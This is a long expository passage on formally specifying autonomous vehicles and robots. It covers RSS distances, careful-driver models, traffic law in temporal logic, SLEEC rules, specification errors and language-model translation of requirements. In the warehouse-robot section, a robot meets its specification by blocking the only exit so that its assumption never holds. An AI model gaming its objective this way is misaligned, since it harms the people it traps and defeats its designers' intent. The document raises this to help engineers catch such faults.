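Limits also depend on context. A driver who accepts 20 metres on a dry road may want 40 on ice. Engineers can account for this by adding variables to the formula, if they know which ones matter. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses an AI model that interprets images and text to adapt a car's safety margins to its surroundings. It reports that road grip and braking ability vary too much for fixed margins. A margin chosen at design time will be unsafe in some conditions or too cautious in others.

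Finally, one person may want two things that conflict, such as safety and progress. For example, an automated car may have to cross a market square where people keep wandering into its path. The safest way to cross is to wait until the way is completely clear. If someone steps in front of the car every two seconds on average, at random moments, and the car needs 20 clear seconds to cross, it will wait about 12 hours on average. Never moving is safer still and would satisfy a requirement never to touch a pedestrian, but the car would never cross the square.

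A human driver would creep forward and expect people to make way, which gets the car across at a slightly higher risk of bumping into someone. For each way of creeping, a program could estimate the risk and the crossing time, and reject any plan that is worse than another on both counts. People have to choose among the remaining plans by deciding how much risk a faster crossing is worth.

### When fairness conflicts with fairness

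Even a single value can lead to conflicting requirements. Suppose a care robot predicts which residents would fall if they got up alone, and asks them to wait for a nurse. Of 100 residents over 85, 50 would fall. Of 100 younger residents, 20 would. Three reasonable definitions of fairness between the two groups are:

- a warning is equally likely to be right in both groups;
- the robot catches the same share of falls in both groups;
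- residents who would not have fallen are equally likely to get a needless warning in both groups.

Suppose the robot meets the first two definitions, with 80 per cent of its warnings right and 80 per cent of falls caught in each group. Among the older residents, it catches 40 falls and gives 50 warnings, so 10 of the 50 people who would have been fine get a needless warning. Among the younger ones, it catches 16 falls and gives 20 warnings, so 4 of the 80 who would have been fine get a needless one. The rates of needless warnings are 20 and 5 per cent, which violates the third definition.

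Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it eliminated false warnings altogether. If p is the share of a group who would fall, r the share of warnings that are right and c the share of falls caught, the rate of needless warnings is

c · p/(1 − p) · (1 − r)/r.

If some warnings are right and some are wrong, two groups with the same r and c but different p must have different rates. A designer who promises a fair robot therefore has to say which kind of unfairness it will have.

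### Agreeing on the numbers

Engineers can end such arguments by adopting a convention. The best-known one for driving is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the legal duty to take "reasonable care" not to harm others. They write that the meaning of "reasonable care" changes over time as courts rule on past accidents.

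RSS interprets this duty through five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Do not cut-in recklessly", and turns them into formulas. Even the simplest rule needed care, because people usually blame the rear driver for a rear-end collision, but not if the car in front rolled backwards down a hill.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

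d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at a rate of only b. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

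Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If the rear car brakes at b = 4 metres per second squared, the distance is 26 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 metres. If b is 6, the distance is about 48 metres. The proof that the cars won't collide is equally valid in both cases. Choosing b in RSS therefore means deciding how close is too close, but in a form that a passenger or a judge is less likely to notice.

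Other conventions give different distances again. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values with a response time of only 0.3 seconds, and notes that the numbers come from traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. *CARE Drive* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI models that interpret images and text respond to reasons when driving, uses the Dutch guideline of staying two seconds behind. In its cyclist scenario, two seconds came to 7.3 metres, which the researchers rounded up to 10 "for safety and realism". *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads such as motorways, sets its own minimum distances, which Alms et al. translate into a formula with a gap of 1.6 seconds at higher speeds.

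| Convention | Following distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| RSS, 1 s response, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 78 m |
| RSS, 1 s response, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 48 m |
| RSS with the example values in Hasuo | 50 m |
| Two-second guideline | 50 m |
| UN Regulation No. 157, as Alms et al. translate it | 40 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these values requires judgement. A very high value for B covers more emergencies but makes the car drive defensively. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and the required distance would rise from 78 metres to 117. They therefore want regulators to set the values.

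The values also affect who is held responsible after a crash. According to Hasuo, RSS appeals to manufacturers partly because a car that respects its principles is not responsible for an accident. Suppose the front driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared to avoid a child, and a car 78 metres behind responds exactly as RSS prescribes but hits the front car. The front driver broke the rules, because RSS limits the front car's braking to 8 metres per second squared.

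*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* cites the criticism that RSS aims to avoid causing accidents rather than to avoid accidents. The criticism is only partly fair, because its fifth rule requires a car to prevent any accident it can without causing another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a related problem. A car may help other road users by departing from the prescribed response, and RSS could then assign responsibility to the wrong car.

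In the overtaking example, RSS is more lenient than the drivers of B and much stricter about C. When A moves back, B becomes the rear car, travelling at only 15 metres per second. With the values above and b = 4, RSS accepts a gap of 13 metres, which all three drivers would call cutting in. For cars that approach each other, RSS requires enough room for both to stop. If A brakes at 6 metres per second squared and C at 4, they need 204 metres between them even at the end of the manoeuvre, so A would have to start 454 metres from C instead of 260. The original proof and RSS both use sensible meanings of "safe", but the proof relied on A getting out of the way in time, whereas RSS also guards against A getting stuck in the wrong lane.

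### Two models of a careful driver

Regulators can also use a person as the standard. Under the United Nations regulation, an automated system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver.

One model uses fixed thresholds. It detects that a car is cutting in once the car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes another 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be dangerous to a degree between 0 and 1. It brakes gently for a small risk and harder as the risk grows. This addresses vagueness directly, although engineers still have to choose the numbers that determine the degree of danger.

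*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. It used 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model brake instead.

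The threshold model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is not as competent and careful as it should be and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

The three crashes do not show that the threshold model is worse than an average driver, because the sample contains only events in which the human driver succeeded and excludes distracted drivers and those who steered to safety. The difference between the models matters more, because regulators put two precise definitions of the same phrase into one regulation. A car maker that compares a system with both could get two different answers about whether a crash was preventable.

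### Turning traffic law into logic

Lawmakers have already settled some disagreements between road users, so many researchers start from traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work. For instance, researchers have written German motorway rules in temporal logic, including those on safe distances and overtaking. More recent projects, such as *Mind the Gaps* (2025) and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), use Prolog, a logic programming language.

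A speed limit is easy to formalise because the law already contains the number. Other rules need an interpretation first. One German rule says that when a driver moves left to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* recounts that Rizaldi and colleagues had to give "endangered" a precise meaning before they could use the rule in a theorem prover, a step they called "concretisation". An obvious option is to define it in terms of a safe distance, but that would again raise the question of how hard the cars can brake.

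Reading a rule literally may not help either. The UK Highway Code tells drivers not to "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a very similar rule for changing lanes, which requires that other drivers can continue undisturbed, and reject it because a car that followed it would end up blocking traffic.

Lawyers can help engineers find a defensible reading of the law. Manas and colleagues describe a method by McLachlan and colleagues that rewrites legal text as structured English and then as logic. The method produces diagrams called "lawmaps", and legal experts check that the result matches the intent of the law. Their review gives the specification an authority that a car maker's own reading would lack.

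But courts rule on particular cases, usually after something has gone wrong. Suppose one court ruled that leaving a gap of 12 metres counted as cutting in, and another that leaving 35 metres did not. Limits of 15, 20 and 30 metres are all consistent with both rulings. People can tolerate this ambiguity because a driving examiner judges each manoeuvre after seeing it, but a proof requires the limit in advance.

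Laws can also conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that the car breaks a rule only when obeying a higher one requires it. The ranking makes the car's choice predictable, but somebody has to decide the order, and the order may need to differ between countries. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that speeding might endanger someone else. A rulebook that ranked saving a life above the speed limit would have been unlawful there.

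### Learning the limit from people

Engineers can also infer the requirement from what drivers do. They might leave d unspecified in the formula for "do not cut in" and record 100 drivers as they move back after overtaking. If 95 of them leave at least 18 metres, the engineers could set d to 18. However, the engineers have to choose the percentage themselves, and a different one would give a different limit.

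Another problem with the recordings is that they show what overtaking drivers do, while the rule exists to protect the drivers they overtake. If most overtaking drivers cut in, the car will learn to do the same.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, derives some of its RSS values from recorded journeys and uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. In the RSS example, using 0.8 seconds instead of 1 reduces the distance from 78 to 70 metres. Observed behaviour can make a convention more realistic, but *VLM-CASE* warns, citing three calibration studies, that values matching average drivers may be too risky in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones.

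To learn what B's driver thinks, researchers could show people recordings and ask whether A cut in. A common statistical model for such answers says that a person accepts a gap of x metres with probability

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))).

The number m is the gap that people accept half the time, and k measures how sharply acceptance rises around it. The three drivers from the beginning would accept a gap of 22 metres in two out of three answers, and so could a single undecided driver. If the researchers pool the answers, they model a stable disagreement as random noise. More answers from the same three people would make the estimate of m more precise but would not bring them closer to agreement.

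*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses driving data to learn how drivers share the work of avoiding a collision. Suppose two merging cars will stay apart only if their braking adds up to 4 metres per second squared. An automated car that assumes the worst about the other driver has to provide all 4. If the data show that drivers in this position usually split the effort equally, it can plan to provide 2. Cosner and colleagues tested their method on real driving data and argue that it avoids the excessive caution of worst-case planning.

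They also propose using it to analyse unsafe driving after the event. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* objects that such a model has no notion of responsibility in the philosophical sense and so cannot assign responsibility for past events. The objection is convincing. If small cars usually give way to lorries, the method will learn that small cars do most of the avoiding, but that does not make their drivers responsible when a lorry hits them.

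### Rules with exceptions

Many expectations are hard to express as a distance or a share of the braking. Researchers have developed a simple language for what they call SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. As *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, each rule has the form "when trigger then response", and it can have exceptions that begin with "unless". A rule for the overtaking car might read:

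- when A is 20 metres ahead of B, then move back within 2 seconds,
- unless another slow car is close ahead, in which case stay out,
- unless an ambulance is coming up behind, in which case move back.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which enforces such rules while a system is running, gives priority to the last exception if both apply. A therefore makes way for the ambulance, but would stay in front of it if the two exceptions were swapped. The order of the lines ranks values, much as a rulebook does, but lawyers, carers and users can read the lines without learning temporal logic.

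*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) shows how people developed the rules for ALMI, a robot that helps with everyday tasks. They started from principles such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. For each principle, they looked for a sign that the robot could act on, such as a person's failure to give assent. Then they matched these signs to the robot's abilities and wrote the rules.

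A model checker can search the finished rules for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. It can also find redundant rules, which a robot obeys automatically by obeying another. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* gives an example of a conflict from health monitoring. A user wants privacy, asks the system to stop monitoring vital signs and does not agree to it alerting anyone, but the assessed risk to the user is high. The check does not determine whether privacy or health should come first, but it allows people to discuss the question before a patient is in danger.

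But the check can miss disagreement. If the three drivers of B each write a rule with their own minimum gap, the rules do not conflict, because a car that leaves 30 metres obeys all of them. The tool would report the rules for 15 and 20 metres as redundant. An engineer who deleted them would adopt the strictest driver's view without discussion. A conflict appears only when somebody with an opposing interest, such as a passenger in a hurry, also writes a rule.

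Who takes part therefore matters greatly. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents software that helps people from different professions write and correct such rules, and reports that an evaluation with four of them showed it to be effective and usable. Four people can reveal whether software is confusing, but they can't represent everyone a care robot or a car will affect.

### A separate verdict for each person

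Engineers can check the car against each person's requirement and publish all the results, without merging everyone's views into one formula. Suppose that A starts 30 metres behind B, as before, and that a passenger in A wants to be back in the left-hand lane within 5.5 seconds. If A moves back at 22 metres, after 5.2 seconds, the results are as follows, with margins given as robustness values, as in signal temporal logic.

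| Person | Requirement | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver of B | gap of at least 15 m | 7 m | satisfied |
| Second driver of B | gap of at least 20 m | 2 m | satisfied |
| Third driver of B | gap of at least 30 m | −8 m | violated |
| Passenger in A | back within 5.5 s | 0.3 s | satisfied |

The table shows the disagreement, and a program can also work out which requirements are compatible. The passenger's deadline allows a gap of at most 25 metres, so no gap satisfies all four people.

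Even with a separate verdict for each person, engineers still have to make a value judgement when they choose the car's gap. A gap of 25 metres fails only the third driver's requirement, by 5 metres. A gap of 27.5 metres fails both the third driver's and the passenger's, but by only 2.5 metres each. Engineers who want to satisfy as many people as possible would choose 25 metres, while those who want to limit the worst disappointment would choose 27.5.

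Somebody also has to decide who gets a row in the table. If it had ten rows for passengers and one for drivers of B, a majority would probably accept a smaller gap.

### Is the precision false?

One objection to all of these methods is that "do not cut in" has no exact limit, so any exact limit misrepresents it. If the limit is 20 metres, a gap of 20.1 metres passes and one of 19.9 fails, although nobody on the road could tell them apart. The word "proved" may then give a disputed number undeserved authority. A regulator who would have rejected the plain statement that the maker chose 20 metres could accept a certificate stating that the car provably does not cut in.

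This concern is realistic for the models of a careful driver. Olleja and colleagues point out that the UN regulation gives the threshold model's values, including the 0.375 metres, without explaining where they come from, although background is available from the Japanese car makers' association. Someone who reads only the regulation could easily take these values for facts about human drivers.

The usual reply is that formalising a norm exposes a choice that people would otherwise make without stating it. A car has to move back at some distance, whether or not anyone writes the number down. The same regulation also supports this reply. Because it includes the values, independent researchers could run the models on 38 near-crashes and show where the models went wrong, which they could not have done with only the words "competent and careful".

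The reply is persuasive only if the numbers are public and people can understand their consequences. It fails if the limit is a trade secret or is spread over the parameters of a neural network. Most drivers will learn little from even a published braking rate of 4 metres per second squared unless someone explains that it means a gap of 78 metres rather than 48.

Engineers can also make their proofs less dependent on any one choice. In the original overtaking example, with C 260 metres away, they can leave d unspecified and prove that A gets back in time for every d below 22 metres. Regulators can then choose any gap in that range without requiring a new proof.

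## Complexity: specifications that are hard to write and check

Once regulators have chosen a gap and a deadline, an engineer still has to write the formula. Suppose everyone agrees that the automated car A must be back in the left-hand lane within 5 seconds and then stay there for at least 2 seconds. Here are four formulas an engineer might write, checked against three journeys, where L means "A is in the left-hand lane".

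| Formula | In the lane only from 3 s to 4 s | Never in the lane | In the lane from 3 s onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_[0,5] L | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| F_[0,5] G_[0,2] L | violated | violated | satisfied |
| G_[0,5] (L → G_[0,2] L) | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| F_[0,5] (L → G_[0,2] L) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Only F_[0,5] G_[0,2] L is correct. F_[0,5] L accepts a car that enters the lane and swerves out again a second later. The formula that begins with G_[0,5] requires A to stay in the lane once it is there, but does not require A to enter it.

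The last formula is true of every possible journey. If A is out of the lane at any moment in the first 5 seconds, L is false, so "if L, then …" is true. If A is in the lane for all 5 seconds, it is also in the lane for the first 2, so the formula is again true. Logicians call such a formula a tautology, and proving it gives no information about the car.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed goes over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic answered F_[0,30] (v > 100 → G_[0,20] (v > 100)). This formula is wrong because the implication is true whenever the speed is 100 or less, so even a parked car satisfies it.

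### Satisfied for the wrong reason

A formula that isn't a tautology can still hold for a reason nobody intended. For example, a rule might require that whenever A is in the right-hand lane and x_A − x_B ≥ 20, it must be in the left-hand lane within 2 seconds. If the model stores positions in kilometres, the condition is true only when A is at least 20 kilometres ahead of the slower car B. This never happens on a 500-metre stretch of road, so the rule is vacuously true, and the model checker reports that A obeys it even if A stays in the wrong lane forever.

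A program can check whether a rule of the form "condition → requirement" holds only because its condition never comes true. It replaces everything after the arrow with "false" and tests whether the model still satisfies the formula. If it does, the condition never came true. Dokhanchi and colleagues apply the same idea to test runs, and their tool reports every run in which the condition never came true, because such a run does not test the rule.

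A formula can also forbid something people want. The formula used so far for "do not cut in", G (A moves back → x_A − x_B ≥ 20), does this. If B's driver speeds up and A gives up overtaking and drops back behind B, x_A − x_B is negative, so the formula forbids A from returning to the left-hand lane, which may be the only safe thing left to do. The fault did not appear in the simple model because B's speed was constant and A never had to give up.

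Sometimes the chosen logic cannot express the requirement at all. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* explains that linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G and F without time limits, cannot express that something always remains possible. For example, it cannot express that A must always be *able* to get back to the left-hand lane. The formula G F L requires A to actually keep returning there. Another logic, CTL, can express the requirement as AG EF L, which means that from every state A can reach, at least one continuation leads to the left-hand lane. But CTL cannot express the LTL formula F G L, "eventually A is in the left-hand lane for good".

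### Specifications that no system can meet

Rules can also conflict. Suppose A must be in the left-hand lane within 2 seconds whenever an ambulance comes up behind, and must never pull in less than 30 metres ahead of B. If the ambulance appears when A is level with B, A can't obey both rules. Getting 30 metres ahead would take 3 seconds at A's present speed and 2.5 seconds even at the 60 mph limit, and dropping behind B would take more than 4 seconds.

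A simple consistency check misses this conflict because it only needs to find one behaviour that satisfies all the rules, and any journey without an ambulance would qualify. Passing the check shows that the specification is satisfiable, but engineers need it to be realizable, meaning that some strategy satisfies it whatever the modelled surroundings do, even if an ambulance arrives at the worst moment.

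A specification can be unrealizable because engineers left out an obvious assumption. Suppose a warehouse robot must keep returning to the loading bay and must never drive into a wall. The model divides the floor into cells and uses a variable to record whether each cell contains a wall. A program searches for a strategy and reports that none exists. The engineers never wrote down that walls stay where they are, so the model allows walls to appear all around the robot.

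They can fix this by adding the assumption that walls never appear or disappear. The robot also has to share an aisle with people, so they assume that the aisle is clear infinitely often (G F clear). The specification now requires the robot to do its job only if this assumption holds, so the robot can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. If it parks across the only exit, the person in the aisle can't leave, the aisle never clears, and the robot has met its specification without delivering anything. A synthesis program may find this strategy because the formula doesn't rule it out.

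Exceptions multiply the cases that a specification must get right. If ten exceptions to a rule can occur in any combination, there are 1,024 cases. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* points out that much of the time in driving lessons goes to special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret them in the same way.

Aviation rules are also hard to formalise. The British Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* describes formalising them all as impracticable. It reports on a project by Webster and colleagues that formalised three passages. One requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left "unless told otherwise". A careless formula might record only that a controller has permitted a right turn at some point, which would allow the aircraft to turn right for the rest of the flight.

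### How often people get it wrong

Dokhanchi and colleagues examined formulas from 30 people who had used ViSpec, a tool that turns a user's drawing of a requirement into a formula. Twenty came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, while the ten from industry had worked with requirements but not necessarily with formal logic. Each participant received ten driving requirements in English, such as keeping the speed below 160 for the first 40 seconds.

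The researchers ran 87 of the resulting formulas through three checks:

- Five formulas failed the validity check, because they were tautologies or impossible to satisfy.
- Nine of the remaining 82 had a redundant part. One user had written that the speed exceeds 100 within 30 seconds and also within 20 seconds, where the requirement was to stay above 100 for 20 seconds.
- Five of the remaining 73 contained a condition that made no difference to the whole.

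Together, the three checks flagged 19 formulas, or 22 per cent. The true share of wrong formulas may well be higher, because the checks examine only the formula itself and not whether it matches what the user meant. F_[0,5] L, for example, would pass all three.

Formulas are also hard to read. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification allows. The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods. Each saw 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

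On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were right more often than wrong about valid specifications. They were mostly wrong about the specifications that a safety check should catch, which allowed the blue team to lose.

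Neither translating the symbols into indented English nor using a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The 45 per cent figure doesn't apply to professional engineers at work, because the task was new to everyone and the stakes were low. The study is still strong evidence against the common claim that people can easily read temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found that none of 25 papers making such claims had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors.

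Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied LTL, which is simpler because it has no time limits. They began after hearing a roboticist make a mistake while explaining LTL to an audience that knew some of it. Nobody else seemed to notice. Over two years they ran three written surveys, with 90 students, 57 students and 29 researchers, and then asked 11 more students to think aloud.

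Both students and researchers made errors, most often when translating English into logic. A typical mistake is to leave out an operator. "The red light is always on" is written G red, but the formula "red" alone describes only the first moment. Greenman and colleagues consider translation from English into logic critical, because a model checker checks the formula it is given, whether or not that formula is correct.

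Professionals who verify software report similar difficulties. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven said that verification is feasible only when requirements are well defined, or that it is of limited use when they are not. Seven found requirements hard to express formally, and five had trouble making a specification strong enough to be useful but weak enough to prove. One said that specifications are harder to understand than the code. The interviewees mostly verify algorithms, cryptography and systems software, whose requirements are usually clearer than driving rules such as "do not cut in".

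### The cost of checking a formula, and of building from it

Checks like those of Dokhanchi and colleagues reduce every question to whether some formula is satisfiable. A formula is a tautology if its negation is unsatisfiable. A part of a specification is redundant if no behaviour satisfies the other parts but violates it. The checks must also account for how conditions are related. If they treat "speed over 100" and "speed over 80" as independent, they miss every fault that depends on the first implying the second.

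Most checks were fast, but one short formula, in which conditions occur only four times, took 11 hours. Dokhanchi and colleagues found that dropping the time limits made the check 36 to 333 times faster on eight formulas. This shortcut is reliable only in some cases. For example, if a formula made up of "eventually" requirements is impossible to satisfy without time limits, it is also impossible to satisfy with them.

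Synthesis, in which a program builds the controller from the formula, takes much more computation. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that its worst-case running time for LTL is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. This expression is 65,536 for n = 4, about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

The two exponentials come from two steps. The program first turns the formula into an automaton, which may have about 2ⁿ states because its states record which parts of the formula are still to be fulfilled. The automaton's choice of next state may depend on the future, for example on whether B ever brakes again. A real controller can't base its choices on future events, so the program has to track the set of all states the automaton could be in, and 2ⁿ states have 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets.

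The usual compromise is GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", a restricted form of LTL. Apart from starting conditions, a GR(1) specification consists of rules for single steps and goals to reach again and again, for both the surroundings and the system:

(G surroundings' rules and G F a₁ and … and G F aₘ) → (G system's rules and G F g₁ and … and G F gₙ)

The warehouse robot fits this form. The rule for the surroundings is that walls do not move, and their recurring goal a₁ is that the aisle is clear. The robot's rule is to stay out of walls, and its recurring goal g₁ is to be at the loading bay. A program can solve such a problem in time polynomial in the number of states.

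But 40 yes-or-no variables already give about a trillion states, so state explosion remains a problem. Deadlines make it worse, because a 2-second limit counted in steps of 0.1 seconds needs a counter with 21 values, which multiplies the number of states by up to 21. GR(1) also has no direct way to require that A eventually returns to the left-hand lane for good. Engineers have to rephrase such requirements, which is another chance to make a mistake.

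### Structured English, ranked rules and partial specifications

One remedy is to restrict the English. FRET, a tool from NASA whose name stands for Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts sentences with a fixed order of parts: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. An engineer might write:

> In overtaking mode, when gap ≥ 20, the planner shall within 2 seconds satisfy left_lane.

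FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and shows its meaning in a diagram. Each permitted word has a single meaning. "When" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" to every moment it is true. Suppose the planner must keep A behind B for 10 seconds "when" the radar fails. If the radar is down for a minute, A may overtake after 10 seconds, while the radar is still down. With "whenever", A must stay behind B until 10 seconds after the radar recovers, which is 70 seconds in total.

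Fixed patterns can cover a large share of what engineers write. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) collected 130 signal temporal logic formulas from research papers and industrial documents. All but 19 fitted one of four simple templates, such as "always, if this happens, then that happens within a certain time". Structured English therefore prevents many translation errors, but it does not help an engineer who chooses the wrong pattern. For example, "the car shall within 5 seconds satisfy left_lane" is well-formed, but a car that enters the left lane and then swerves out again still satisfies it.

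Larger sets of requirements must also be checked to ensure that they can all be satisfied at once. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) develops a method for this and describes efficient validation of such sets as an important open problem. As the ambulance example showed, passing this check is necessary but does not guarantee that a specification is correct.

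When rules conflict, engineers can rank them. The rulebooks mentioned earlier work roughly as follows. Each rule has a measure of how badly a plan violates it, such as metres short of a required distance or seconds spent across a line. To compare two plans, the program starts with the highest-ranked rule and picks the plan that violates it less. If the plans tie, it goes on to the next rule.

In the ambulance example, suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, making way for the ambulance second, and leaving 30 metres in front of B third. Car A then pulls in after 2 seconds with a gap of 20 metres. If the last two rules are swapped, A waits another second and delays the ambulance. Both rankings give A a defined action, which it did not have when all the rules were absolute.

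A serious weakness of a strict ranking is that even the slightest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If staying within a solid line ranks above leaving a gap to a parked van, the car will pass the van with 5 centimetres to spare rather than cross the line by 10 centimetres. Engineers can group rules or ignore small violations, but then they also have to choose the groups and thresholds. Ten rules can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and a mistake in the order may show only when two particular rules conflict.

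Engineers can also write a partial specification, which covers only what people can state clearly, such as the absence of collisions, and leaves comfort and courtesy to testing. The three passages from the Rules of the Air are an example. This is sensible as long as nobody takes a proof of the partial specification as proof that the system meets every requirement, because an aircraft that obeys all three passages may still violate other rules in the 15,000 words.

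### No formula for a pedestrian

None of these remedies works for perception. "The detector reports every pedestrian" is clear English, but a proof would need a mathematical definition of the images that contain a pedestrian. There are about 10^4,300,000 possible images of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, far too many to list. People recognise pedestrians behind prams, in costumes and in the rain, and tell them apart from statues and posters, but nobody has a rule for doing this from pixel values.

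A different kind of detector wouldn't help, because the definition would be missing even if programmers had written the detector by hand. The robustness properties in verification competitions avoid the problem because they only require comparing an image with slightly altered copies of itself.

In practice, developers use labelled photographs as the specification. But a million photographs specify the right answer only for those million images. A network can also classify the photographs correctly for the wrong reason. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* mentions systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in X-rays but relied on irrelevant features of the images. It adds that medical experts disagree about which features matter, so even the labels can be uncertain.

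A better approach is to specify the whole car and derive what the detector must do. Suppose the car must not hit a pedestrian, travels at 13 metres per second, responds within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop, so the detector must report any pedestrian in its path before the car gets that close. This requirement is about positions on the road, which are known exactly in a simulator because the simulator sets them, so a program can test the detector without any formula over pixels.

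This makes the requirement testable, but a proof would still have to cover every image that a real pedestrian could produce. Engineers could avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to stop for any solid object above a certain size. The car would then brake for a cardboard box, and the sensors would still have to detect the object.

Lu, Isaku and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that AI models which handle both images and text have great potential for developing such systems. Such a model could judge whether a detector missed a pedestrian in a picture. That would be useful for testing, but the definition of a pedestrian would then depend on another neural network, which makes its own errors.

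### Translation by language models

For requirements that do have a formula, a language model could write it. He et al. were, to their knowledge, the first to translate free English into signal temporal logic automatically. Examples were scarce because companies rarely publish their requirements, and even more rarely the matching formulas. He et al. therefore generated random new formulas using the statistics from their 130 formulas, produced several English versions of each with a grammar, and trained a transformer on the pairs.

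One of their examples requires that whenever a motor's voltage becomes zero, its speed must, within 100 time units, become zero and stay there for at least 20. The formula is

G (rise(V_Mot = 0) → F_[0,100] G_[0,20] (Spd_Act = 0)),

in which "rise" marks the moment at which a condition becomes true. The part with F and G has the same structure as the correct formula for returning to the lane. He and colleagues report high translation quality for patterns that were well represented in training. This is a limited success, because a grammar produces more regular English than engineers do.

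Current language models are trained on far more English, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warned in 2025 that they are prone to errors and hallucinations when translating requirements, and that this work needs accurate human supervision.

Even a low error rate per requirement is a problem when a system has many requirements. If a model translates 95 per cent of requirements correctly and its errors are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of translating all of a set of 20 correctly. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance is 82 per cent. Scores that count matching symbols are also misleading. The formulas F_[0,5] G_[0,2] L and G_[0,2] F_[0,5] L contain the same symbols, but a car that is in the lane only from 3 to 4 seconds violates the first and satisfies the second.

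Human supervision is needed, but the experiments above suggest it may be unreliable. An engineer who reads the model's formula and approves it does much the same task as the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiments, who tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. A fluent explanation from the same model could make errors even harder to notice, since it may describe the intended requirement instead of the formula.

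A more promising method is to ask people about behaviours. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a program for users who know what they want but can't write temporal logic. Users label behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable and answer questions in ordinary language when they can. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it, so the program can start with millions of candidates.

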